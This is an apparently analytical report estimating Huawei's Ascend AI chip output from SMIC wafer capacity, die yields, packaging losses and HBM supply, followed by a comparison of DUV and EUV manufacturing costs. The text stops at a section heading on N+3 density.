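In the 2026 teardown of the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner reported that the chip's middle and smallest processor cores could not hold their rated maximum frequencies, and gave heat, power and stability as possible causes. An overheated phone slows even a die with no defects, so the result may reflect the phone's cooling or power budget. If weak dies were the cause, Huawei must have accepted dies that could not sustain their rated frequencies, which would raise its parametric yield but worsen the product.

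The teardown also gives a reason to expect slower chips from N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found only one kind of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, with two fins in each n-type and p-type transistor. TSMC's N6 also offers faster cells with three fins per transistor, which designers use on the circuit paths that limit the clock speed. If SMIC offers no such cells, Huawei has fewer ways to fix a slow path and may have to choose between a lower rated speed and more rejected dies.

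### Losses in packaging

An Ascend 910C package contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these ten parts has the same independent chance *p* of surviving assembly, the packaging yield is *p*¹⁰. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived assembly, which implies a *p* of 97.2%, or a 2.8% chance of losing each part.

TSMC does much better with larger packages. According to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), a TSMC vice president said yields were consistently above 98% on packages 5.5 times the size of the largest pattern a scanner can print at once. With ten parts, a 98% yield would require a *p* of 99.8%.

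Factories test dies before packaging because a bad die wastes everything packaged with it. If Huawei had 1,000 dies for the 910C, 39% of them working, and paired them without testing, it would assemble 500 packages and use 4,000 memory stacks, but only 76 packages (15%) would contain two working dies. With perfect testing, it would assemble 195 packages from the 390 good dies and use 1,560 stacks. Assembly losses would reduce the number of working packages in both cases.

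Wafer tests miss some faults because a die can't always run at full power and temperature while it is still on the wafer. If 3% of the dies that pass are bad, about 6% of two-die packages will fail even when the assembly is perfect. Packaging losses measured at the final test may therefore include dies that were too slow or unstable before packaging.

Stacking logic dies makes early testing harder. In Epoch AI's example, a phone die yields 70%, so about half of untested stacked pairs work. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² AI die would yield 12%, and about 1% of untested pairs would work. Huawei plans to stack logic in its phone chips first and in Ascend chips only from 2030.

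A factory can leave out dies that failed their tests if it bonds dies individually onto a wafer, but not if it bonds two whole wafers together. An academic quoted in techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* says Huawei chose to bond whole wafers because export controls restrict the equipment for bonding individual dies. That explanation is in doubt, because Epoch AI lists both types of bonding machine as not subject to export controls.

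Whole-wafer bonding could leave fewer wafers for AI chips. Huawei's stacked 2026 Kirin has a footprint 62.5% as large as the Kirin 9030's, so two full layers would use 25% more silicon. If SMIC makes both on N+3 with a D0 of 0.20, the share of defect-free chips would fall from 76% to 70%. Each working phone chip would then need about a third more wafer area, before counting any bonding failures.

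Evidence on Chinese packaging yield is thin. Tom's Hardware repeats the 75% figure from CSIS, and Epoch AI assumes 80% without giving a source. Many of the 910Cs from that period contained dies made by TSMC, so the 75% reflects packaging more than SMIC's wafers. In 2025 Patel and colleagues assumed that Chinese packaging yields were lower than those of leading foreign firms, but did not publish their figure. They also calculated that 13 million memory stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this calculation allows for no packaging losses. At a 75% yield, the same stacks would make about 1.2 million.

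The Ascend 950DT should be somewhat easier to package because it has four memory stacks instead of eight. If it also has two input/output dies beside its two compute dies, it contains eight parts, and a *p* of 97.2% gives a packaging yield of about 80%. The 950PR may have an even higher yield, because its memory appears to sit further from the compute dies, which suggests less demanding connections.

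### Failures in use

No published source gives a failure rate for Ascend chips after delivery. CSIS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that even Huawei employees found the company's AI software unstable and prone to crashing. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. Software, networking or faulty chips could cause such problems, and neither account distinguishes between these causes. The problems are a reason to lower estimates of the installed chips' useful computing power, but not of the number of chips Huawei produces.

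### Which losses a published yield includes

An estimator has to decide which losses a reported yield already includes before multiplying it by anything else. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each figure.

| Published figure | Defects | Missed speed or power limits | Packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 of 0.14 on N+2 (Patel and colleagues, 2023) | Yes | No | No |
| About 20% for the 910B and 910C (ChosunBiz, Reuters) | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
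| Close to 40% for the 910C (Financial Times) | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| About 20% for the 910B (CSIS) | Yes | Probably | No |
| 30% for AI processors (Morgan Stanley) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| About 75% for the 910C (CSIS) | No | Perhaps some | Yes |
| 80% for Ascend packages (Epoch AI) | No | No | Yes |

Huawei's 60% target for the 910C doesn't clarify what the Financial Times's figure includes. TrendForce describes 60% as the industry standard for similar chips but doesn't say whether that standard includes dies with disabled cores.

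Without better data, a reasonable range for parametric yield is 60% to 95%, with a central value of 85%. The central value is nearer the top of the range because Huawei is short of advanced wafers, which gives it a strong incentive to set limits that most working dies can meet. For packaging yield in late 2026, the range should be 70% to 90%, with a central value of 80%. The low end allows for problems with a new package, and the high end for nearly two years of improvement since the CSIS figure.

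Together, the central values leave 68% of defect-free dies in working packages, and the extremes leave 42% and 86%. An estimate that starts from the 20% yield CSIS reported should normally apply only the packaging yield. CSIS calculated that 50,000 wafers a month, all used for the 910C, would supply enough fully functional dies for 400,000 chips. A packaging yield of 75% reduces that to 300,000. Also applying a parametric yield of 85% would reduce it to 255,000, but this would probably subtract the same slow dies twice.

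## From wafers to finished AI chips

CSIS's figure of 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month comes from running the estimation chain forwards with SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers, about 80 dies per wafer and a yield of 20%:

50,000 × 80 × 20% = 800,000 working dies a month

With two dies in each chip, that comes to 4.8 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses. This is more than three times the number of Ascend chips, across all models, that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

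The calculation assumes that SMIC meets its target and uses every wafer for the 910C. CSIS itself thought the second assumption unlikely, because Huawei also needs 7nm-class chips for phones, laptops, servers and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. SMIC was making 20,000 wafers a month at the time. If a third went to the 910C and 75% of packages survived assembly, SMIC's wafers would supply 40,000 chips a month, a tenth of the headline figure. The one-third share comes from Morgan Stanley's forecast that SMIC would use 7,000 of its 22,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025.

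A unit error can distort an estimate as much as a bad assumption. In 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works. At yields of 20% to 40%, that many wafers a month would supply 3.8 to 7.7 million working dies a year, so Patel and colleagues probably meant "per year".

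### Working backwards from 1.5 million chips

The chain also runs in reverse, from finished chips to wafers. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs. The 1.07 million 950s contain 2.14 million compute dies. At a defect density (D0) of 0.20, a wafer has about 64 defect-free dies of that size, so Huawei needs

2,140,000 ÷ 64 ÷ 12 ≈ 2,800 wafers a month

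The table shows the same calculation for the range of defect densities on N+3, then adds the later losses. About 68% of defect-free dies end up in working packages under the central assumptions, and 42% under the most pessimistic ones.

| D0 on N+3 | Defect-free dies per wafer | Wafers per month, no later losses | Wafers per month, 68% survive | Wafers per month, 42% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
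| 0.15 | 78 | 2,300 | 3,400 | 5,400 |
| 0.20 | 64 | 2,800 | 4,100 | 6,600 |
| 0.30 | 43 | 4,100 | 6,100 | 9,900 |

The central result, 4,100 wafers a month, is far below every published capacity figure. Even the worst case is half of the 20,000 that Nikkei's sources gave as the upper bound on national output in early 2026.

The 950s' wafer use should be compared with the wafers that could have become chips during 2026. With a five-month lag from wafer to finished chip, SMIC started these wafers between August 2025 and July 2026. If starts stayed at 20,000 a month through late 2025 and then rose steadily towards 40,000 in December 2026, they would average about 23,000 a month over that August-to-July period, and the 950s would take 18% of them.

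The 430,000 910Cs are harder to convert into wafers, because SMIC may not have made their dies.

### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC made Ascend dies for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei, in breach of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million of these dies, while Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers through one such company, Sophgo. SMIC would need 181,000 wafers to make 2.9 million working dies at the yield CSIS reported for it, or nine months of its entire 7nm production at 20,000 wafers a month.

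Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the others were single-die 910Bs, the chips shipped over the two years contained about 1.97 million logic dies. At a packaging yield of 75%, Huawei would have used 2.6 million dies to make them. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC dies in the 910C.

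Patel and colleagues nevertheless expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or close to 2.5 million, though many would have to wait for memory. At 16 to 32 good dies per wafer, this would take 6,500 to 13,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 is near the low end of that range.

If SMIC made 2.5 million dies, Huawei entered 2026 with about 2.8 million in storage, and this year's 910Cs need no new wafers. If SMIC made almost none, Huawei had fewer than 300,000 TSMC dies left. In that case, since 430,000 910Cs require about 1.08 million dies at a packaging yield of 80%, SMIC would have to supply nearly 800,000. At CSIS's figure of 16 good dies per wafer, that would take another 4,100 wafers a month. Using central estimates of defect and packaging losses, all of Huawei's 2026 Ascends would need between 4,100 and 8,200 wafers a month, depending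 on how many dies SMIC had already made.

Huawei was using up a stock of memory at the same time. Epoch AI starts from 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese firms bought before the December 2024 controls, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It estimates that 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each used 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because it thinks smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips, leaving more of the stockpile unused. It infers the smuggling from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls its estimate of the smuggled amount highly speculative.

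The remainder also depends on Huawei's share of the original stockpile, and would support only 150,000 910Cs if that share were 70% instead of 80%. The 910C makes up 29% of the estimate for 2026 and relies on a stock that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this year, so the rise from 800,000 to 1.5 million chips is a poor basis for a straight-line projection to 2027.

### 200,000 or 800,000 chips in 2025

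Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, gave a much lower figure for 2025, saying Huawei's Ascend production capacity would be "at or below 200,000" (The National, 2025). Patel and colleagues rejected this figure as far too low, and their own estimate of 805,000 is four times as high. Epoch AI later arrived at 800,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, also used 800,000, but as a "very aggressive" assumption that was double the highest public estimates.

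The National contrasted Kessler's figure with Jefferies' forecast of nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month, but the two are compatible. At a packaging yield of 75% and 16 good dies per wafer, making 200,000 910Cs a year takes about 2,800 wafers a month, or 6% of Jefferies' figure.

Kessler's figure is much harder to reconcile with the TSMC dies. Two million of the dies would make 750,000 910Cs after packaging losses, and government officials had told CSIS about them months earlier. Kessler most likely counted only chips with Chinese-made logic, which is one way to read "production capacity". He may also have counted only 910Cs, or been wrong.

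None of these sources is neutral. Kessler was responsible for the export controls and had a reason to show that they worked. Patel and colleagues were arguing for tighter controls on memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 isn't a fully independent check, since it uses the same figure of 13 million memory stacks and takes other inputs from SemiAnalysis. Even so, about 800,000 is the better figure for Ascends that Huawei finished in 2025, because known stocks of dies and memory were large enough to make them. The number with logic dies made by SMIC could have been 200,000 or fewer.

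### Where the other wafers went

If Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 8,200 wafers a month, SMIC used the rest of its 7nm-class wafers for something else or made fewer than analysts think.

Phone chips can take up many wafers, since the Kirin 9030 competes with the Ascend 950 for the N+3 lines. At the central yields, a wafer supplies about 289 usable Kirin dies, so every 10 million phone chips a year take 2,900 wafers a month. Epoch AI says only that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones. If 40 million phones a year needed a new 7nm-class chip, those chips would take 11,500 wafers a month, more than all the Ascend chips use.

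SMIC also has a commercial reason to prefer phone chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it gave the Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because smaller dies made better business sense. They thought Huawei could easily reduce its phone production to make room for AI chips, since TSMC could still make processors for other Chinese phone makers, including Oppo and Xiaomi.

Other AI chip designers also use SMIC's advanced capacity. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column on a Chinese business site, gives Huawei 43% of that capacity in 2026 and Cambricon, its main domestic rival in AI chips, 11%. At 23,000 wafers a month, those shares equal 9,900 and 2,500 wafers. If Huawei's share includes phone chips and its Ascend AI chips take 4,100 wafers, 5,800 remain for phones, enough for about 20 million. If the share covers only AI chips, Huawei is getting more wafers than its 2026 Ascends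 require. A column is weak evidence for such precise percentages, but few other figures for the split have appeared.

These uses account for most of the wafers at the lower capacity estimates. The Ascends would take 4,100 to 8,200 wafers a month, 40 million phone chips 11,500 and Cambricon 2,500. The total is 18,000 to 22,000, compared with an average of 23,000 starts. But SMIC would have had about twice as many wafers if it had capacity for 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, as Patel and colleagues forecast, and ran it nearly full. Chips for Huawei's servers and network equipment could use some of the extra wafers, although Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC still makes many of those chips for Huawei through intermediaries. Some of the capacity was probably not yet running, and some dies may be waiting for memory.

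Poor yields explain much less. Suppose SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for the 950 alone and got only 1.07 million finished chips from them. About nine of the 143 dies on each wafer would end up in finished chips. With the usual later losses, the defect density would have to be about 0.60, more than twice what CSIS's figures imply for N+2. At that density, only 43% of phone chips would be free of defects. CSIS reported 50–70% for phone chips on the older process, so N+3 would have to be very poor, and Huawei probably would not have chosen it for both of its main products.

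### Memory or wafers

The scarcer of logic and memory limits the number of finished chips:

**finished chips = the smaller of (usable logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield**

Analysts disagree about whether logic or HBM is scarcer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that HBM was the bottleneck. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory-chip maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought SMIC could make enough logic for more than 5 million. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM is the limit through 2028, but adds that its figures would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first.

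By contrast, Liang and Li wrote in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES in July 2026 that SMIC's 7nm-class capacity was the immediate constraint, with 15 chipmakers competing for it. The column on 钛媒体 gave the same number four days earlier, so the two articles may share a source. Wafer prices also suggest that capacity is tight. James reports that SMIC told customers in August to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices, but the increases apply to the whole company, not just the 7nm lines.

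Newer reports suggest that memory is the limit on Huawei's output of its best chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said in September that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the Ascend 950DT to more than RMB 250,000 (about $37,000). The price had risen 20% to 50% in two months, which Reuters linked to the cost of HBM. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

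*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a November report in The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. Huawei told customers that most of this memory would come from Samsung and SK Hynix, which US rules bar from selling it to China. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

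Huawei's request that customers supply memory is the strongest evidence in this dispute, because Huawei would gain nothing from that memory unless it expected to have logic dies to package with it. However, the report relies on anonymous smugglers and customers and gives no volumes.

It is also unclear how much HBM China makes. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was producing it in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the maker. Epoch AI's estimate includes 240,000 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. These chips need about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. If the two companies delivered far less, the 2026 total would be closer to 1.26 million Ascends, unless smuggled memory filled the gap.

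The 950PR, though, probably uses a slower and more plentiful memory similar to LPDDR, the kind in phones, so a shortage of HBM wouldn't limit its production. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this approach as unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei adopted it for half of its expected 2026 output. This choice is the main reason Epoch AI's total is so much higher than the 250,000 to 300,000 chips that Patel and colleagues expected from domestic HBM. If logic dies were plentiful, Huawei could respond to the HBM shortage by making more 950PRs. The planned 750,000 may reflect demand, the supply of the slower memory, packaging capacity or a shortage of SMIC's wafers.

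The limit may also differ between companies. According to CSIS, Huawei has more influence over SMIC than any other customer, enough to restrict its rivals' access to wafers. Huawei could therefore be short of HBM while smaller designers are short of wafers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand, which would be true whether it was short of HBM or wafers.

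Wafers are likely to matter more in 2027. Until November 2026, foreign factories could make chips at 16nm and below for Chinese designers without a licence if they certified that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The United States ended that arrangement with a rule issued on 16 November that took effect three days later, according to 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). Designers must now apply for a licence or have the US government classify a chip as uncontrolled. TSMC has reportedly suspended the affected orders, although it did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

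The rule covers many phone, car and network chips, so it weakens the argument that other phone makers will leave SMIC's lines free for AI. Moving 20 million of their Kirin-sized processors to SMIC would take another 5,800 wafers a month. Some of the displaced chips would suit SMIC's 14nm lines, but using those lines would make them harder to convert to 7nm. Chips from wafers started after the rule took effect will mostly appear in the second quarter of 2027 or later.

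HBM supply should improve over the same period. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM production will rise from 5,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 55,000 in 2027. Epoch AI treats these figures as year-end rates. Together with the five-month lag, this assumption cuts its 2026 estimate for chips with domestic HBM by three quarters. Most of CXMT's 2026 expansion will therefore affect Huawei's output in 2027. A forecast for that year should calculate the logic and memory limits separately for each product, then use the lower one.

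### Low, middle and high estimates

For late 2026, the middle inputs are 40,000 wafer starts a month, a 30% share for Ascend, 64 defect-free dies per wafer, 85% parametric yield and 80% packaging yield. If all the Ascend wafers go to the 950, then

40,000 × 30% × 64 × 85% × 80% ÷ 2 ≈ 261,000 chips a month

This is what the logic supply would allow if memory were unlimited. It is equivalent to 3.1 million a year, but SMIC did not start wafers at this rate for the whole of 2026.

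The share for Ascend is the least certain input. The low value of 15% is slightly below the 18% that the 950s needed in the backward calculation. The middle value is based on Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 out of 22,000 wafers for AI chips in 2025, reduced slightly to account for other designers. Patel and colleagues' figure of at most 20,000 out of 60,000 wafers for 2026 gives a similar share. The high value is the 43% in the 钛媒体 column, assuming that none of that 43% goes to phones.

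In the table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values. The last column compares the squared logarithm of each input's high-to-low ratio, a standard way to divide up the uncertainty in a product of several inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Chips per month, low input | Chips per month, high input | Contribution to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers for Ascend | 15% | 30% | 43% | 131,000 | 374,000 | 48% |
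| Wafer starts per month | 27,000 | 40,000 | 58,000 | 176,000 | 379,000 | 25% |
| Defect-free dies per wafer | 43 | 64 | 78 | 175,000 | 318,000 | 15% |
| Parametric yield | 60% | 85% | 95% | 184,000 | 292,000 | 9% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% | 228,000 | 294,000 | 3% |

The estimate ranges from 37,000 chips a month with all five inputs at their low values to 832,000, or 23 times as many, with all five at their high values. The inputs are very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by that much. If the errors are independent, adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root gives a more realistic range of about 100,000 to 465,000 chips a month, or 1.2 to 5.6 million a year.

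The errors are partly correlated. A poorly controlled process increases defects and makes working dies vary more in speed, which widens the range. But new production lines usually start with low yields, so a very high wafer count is less likely to coincide with the best yield.

The same inputs can be used to test whether memory limited production in 2026. At an average of 23,000 wafer starts a month, a 30% share would have allowed about 1.8 million 950s, well above the 1.07 million in Epoch AI's estimate. A 15% share would have allowed only 900,000, so wafers would have been the limit. The wafer and memory limits would have been equal at a share of about 18%, or higher if SMIC also had to make dies for the 910C.

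A reliable figure for the share of wafers that SMIC gives to Ascend would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better yield figure would. If the share were known to be 30%, the late-2026 range would narrow to 133,000–410,000 chips a month. Knowing the exact defect density would narrow it only to 108,000–449,000.

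## Comparing the cost of DUV production with EUV-based 5nm

Making advanced chips without EUV costs more, but published figures for the difference range from 20% to "several times". Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. The 20% figure is the extra cost of processing a wafer, the figures around 50% compare prices, and "several times" makes sense only as the cost of a working die.

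### Wafer, die and transistor costs

The cost of a wafer covers machines, materials, labour and energy, and it is the same however many of the dies work. The cost of a good die also depends on yield:

**cost per good die = cost per wafer ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)**

Dividing that by the number of transistors on the die gives the cost per working transistor. This is the fairest measure for comparing processes of different density, because a denser process fits the same circuit into less silicon.

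The price gap between 5nm and 7nm can be large per wafer but small per chip. In 2020 CSET modelled TSMC's prices and estimated $16,988 for a 5nm wafer and $9,346 for a 7nm one, which makes the 5nm wafer 82% more expensive for the buyer. For a large chip of about 600 mm², it estimated $238 at 5nm and $233 at 7nm, a difference of only 2%. Those figures imply 71 chips from a 5nm wafer and 40 from a 7nm wafer, so the 7nm version must have been a bigger die with the same circuit. All these prices come from one model, and Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, noted that the press articles on leading-edge wafer prices all quoted the same CSET paper.

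A foundry's price differs from its cost because it includes a profit margin and depends on what customers will pay. Suppose TSMC sells a wafer for $10,000 that costs $5,000 to make, and SMIC sells a similar one for $14,500 that costs $6,000. SMIC's price is then 45% higher than TSMC's although its cost is only 20% higher, and its margin is 59% of the price against TSMC's 50%. A subsidised foundry could charge less than its costs. Prices can also rise while costs stay the same. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%* attributes SMIC's increase to memory demand that tightened capacity.

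### The 2023 estimate of wafer cost

The most cited cost estimate comes from the 2023 article in which Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could make 5nm chips economically with DUV machines. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%, and that lithography made up about 30% of the cost of a 5nm process. The whole wafer would therefore cost

30% × 55% = 16.5% to 30% × 60% = 18%

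more than one made with EUV. They rounded this to about 20%. They also warned that yield would probably suffer, which would push the real figure higher.

The calculation leaves the other 70% of the process cost unchanged. That is reasonable only if "lithography costs" already includes the additional deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection that multi-patterning needs, and Patel and colleagues did not say whether it does. Each exposure would also cost more if SMIC's scanners print fewer wafers an hour than assumed in the estimate. The table sets the cost of the EUV-based wafer at 100 and shows two hypothetical changes.

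| Case | Lithography | Everything else | Wafer cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV-based 5nm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 2023 estimate, low | 46.5 | 70 | 116.5 |
| 2023 estimate, high | 48 | 70 | 118 |
| Other steps cost 10% more | 48 | 77 | 125 |
| DUV lithography costs another 25% | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Both changes | 60 | 77 | 137 |

A wafer-cost ratio of 1.2 is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range, and 1.4 would not be surprising.

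A DUV factory saves money by not buying EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* reported that TSMC's N5 process could use EUV on up to 14 layers, and that each layer needed one machine for about every 45,000 wafers a month. At the reported price of about $120 million each, 14 machines would cost $1.68 billion. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $620 a wafer, or less than 4% of CSET's 5nm wafer price.

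Buying the extra immersion scanners reduces the saving further. *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a Korean article reposted on SemiWiki, reported that a layer needing one or two EUV exposures takes at least four with DUV. If all 14 layers took four exposures, the factory would need about 27 immersion scanners, each running at the speed Patel and colleagues assumed for SMIC and available 80% of the time. Together, the scanners would cost as much as the EUV machines if each cost about $62 million.

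Longer production time also adds cost. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC takes about eight months to go from a blank wafer to a packaged Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware. 3DTested divides this into six months in the factory and two in packaging and module assembly. If an EUV process took three months in the factory, financing the unfinished wafers for the extra three months would add only about 1% to their cost at an interest rate of 8%. Slower learning probably costs more, since engineers who change an early step may wait half a year to see the effect on finished wafers. The 2026 chip estimates use a five-month lag. With an eight-month lag, the wafer starts behind that year's chips would average about 21,000 a month instead of 23,000.

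Masks are a fixed cost for each design, so their cost per wafer depends on volume. Suppose the additional masks for one chip cost $10 million. The Ascend 950 needs roughly 49,000 wafers a year at the central estimates, so the masks would add about $200 a wafer over a year's production. A small designer that ordered 1,000 wafers would pay an extra $10,000 for each, more than CSET's price for a 7nm wafer. Multi-patterning therefore raises the cost per wafer more for China's smaller AI chip designers than for Huawei.

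### How yield changes the answer

For dies of the same size, the cost ratio between SMIC and TSMC is

**cost ratio = wafer-cost ratio × TSMC's yield ÷ SMIC's yield**

With the Poisson model, this becomes 1.2 × exp(A × difference in D0). The table uses a D0 of 0.07 for TSMC. For SMIC, it uses the low and high readings for N+2 (0.14 and 0.242) and the central estimate for N+3 (0.20).

| Die area, sq mm | TSMC yield at 0.07 | Cost ratio, SMIC at 0.14 | Cost ratio, SMIC at 0.20 | Cost ratio, SMIC at 0.242 |
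|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (Kirin 9030) | 91% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 400 (Ascend 950) | 76% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 665 (Ascend 910B and 910C) | 63% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

At the highest defect density, SMIC gets 16 good 665 mm² dies from a wafer on which TSMC would get about 50. SMIC's 20% higher wafer processing cost accounts for only a small part of the resulting gap in cost per die. At a D0 of 0.14, the gap for the same die is half as large. Whether a large AI die costs two or four times as much at SMIC as at TSMC therefore depends on whether CSIS or the Financial Times is right about Huawei's yield.

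The table favours SMIC because its wafer cost is for a hypothetical DUV-based 5nm process, while two of its defect densities come from N+2, which is less dense and easier to make. A true 5nm process would probably have more defects. For the Ascend 950, the full N+3 defect density range of 0.15 to 0.30 gives cost ratios of 1.7 to 3.0.

Defect clustering widens the cost gap a little. Fitting the negative binomial model (α = 2) to a 20% yield on the largest die gives cost ratios of 1.7, 2.8 and 4.0 for the three die sizes. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 25-core 910B, requiring only 24 working cores raises SMIC's yield from 20% to 36% and TSMC's from 63% to 77%, which lowers the cost ratio from 3.8 to 2.6.

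Other yield estimates from 2025 produce similar costs. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar, who, discussing Huawei's phones, put SMIC's 7nm yield at 60–70%, up from below 40% at launch. At those yields, a 140 mm² phone chip would cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as TSMC's.

LaPedus also quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who modelled a phone processor, a medium AI chip and a large one, and estimated yields from 46% down to 25% on a 7nm-class process. If the 46% yield is for the phone chip and the 25% yield is for a 665 mm² die, the cost ratios are 2.4 and 3.0. Wang's phone figure is much worse than the one in the table and conflicts with Sankar's.

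### Prices of 40% to 50% above TSMC's

The best-known price comparison is a February 2024 Financial Times report that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5nm and 7nm products, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. The information came from three people connected to Chinese chip designers. They could know the prices SMIC quotes, but would have little reason to know its costs.

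The same report put SMIC's 7nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's. That ratio fits a large AI die, where a 20% yield is just under a third of the 63% that TSMC's defect density implies, but not a phone chip. On a 140 mm² die, a third of TSMC's yield would be about 30%, which implies a D0 of 0.86.

Foundries commonly sell whole wafers, so the customer pays for the bad dies. With wafers at 1.4 to 1.5 times TSMC's price and a third of its yield, a customer would pay 4.2 to 4.5 times as much for each good die. If SMIC instead charged per good die at a 50% premium, it would absorb most of the loss from defects. It is unclear from the Financial Times's summary whether its sources meant the price per wafer or per good die.

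Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at the Korean broker Kiwoom Securities, also expected SMIC's 5nm price to be 50% higher than TSMC's, according to the article on SemiWiki. Park attributed the difference to SMIC's low yield, about 30% against more than 90% at TSMC. The forecast was for a process that SMIC had not yet put into volume production. It may not be independent evidence, because the Financial Times report also gave a yield of a third of TSMC's and a premium of about half.

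Other outlets then reported Park's price as a cost. Wccftech picked up the Kiwoom data from a tipster on social media and wrote of increased costs. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) cited Wccftech for the claim that SMIC's 5nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's. A "50% higher cost" in a later article probably comes from Park's forecast.

### Costs "several times" higher

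The strongest claim came from unnamed chip engineers, who told Asia Times shortly after the Financial Times report that making 5nm chips with DUV was technically possible but could cost several times as much as with EUV. They thought SMIC might achieve yields of 50% at 7nm and 30–40% at 5nm.

They can't have meant that the wafer costs three times as much. If lithography is 30% of the cost of an EUV-based wafer and nothing else changes, lithography would have to cost 7.7 times as much to triple the total. But the claim is consistent with their own yields if it refers to the cost per good die. Asia Times gives TSMC's 5nm yield as 80% in 2019. At that yield and a wafer-cost ratio of 1.2, SMIC's good dies would cost 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as TSMC's. With Kiwoom's later figure of 90% for TSMC, they would cost 2.7 to 3.6 times as much.

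Burn Lin, who championed immersion lithography as a vice president at TSMC, is sometimes cited in support of such multiples, but the two accounts of his interviews cited here don't give one. In October 2023, Lin told Bloomberg that SMIC should be able to reach 5nm with the ASML machines it already had (Taipei Times, 2023). In another interview, summarised in Moomoo's *Restricting TSMC benefits SMIC, multi-patterning prohibitively costly, said lithography guru*, he said that DUV-based 5nm would need at least quadruple patterning, which is slow and expensive and reduces yield.

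| Source | Published difference | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 2023 | About 20% more | Cost per wafer, DUV against EUV at 5nm | Own estimate |
| Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware, 2024 | 40–50% more | SMIC's prices at 5nm and 7nm | Three people connected to chip designers |
| Engineers, via Asia Times, 2024 | Several times | Cost at 5nm, probably per good die | Unnamed engineers |
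| Kiwoom, via SemiWiki, 2025 | 50% more | Expected 5nm price | Analyst's forecast |
| TrendForce, 2025 | Up to 50% more | Kiwoom's price, reported as wafer cost | Repeats Wccftech |

### N+3 is less dense than 5nm

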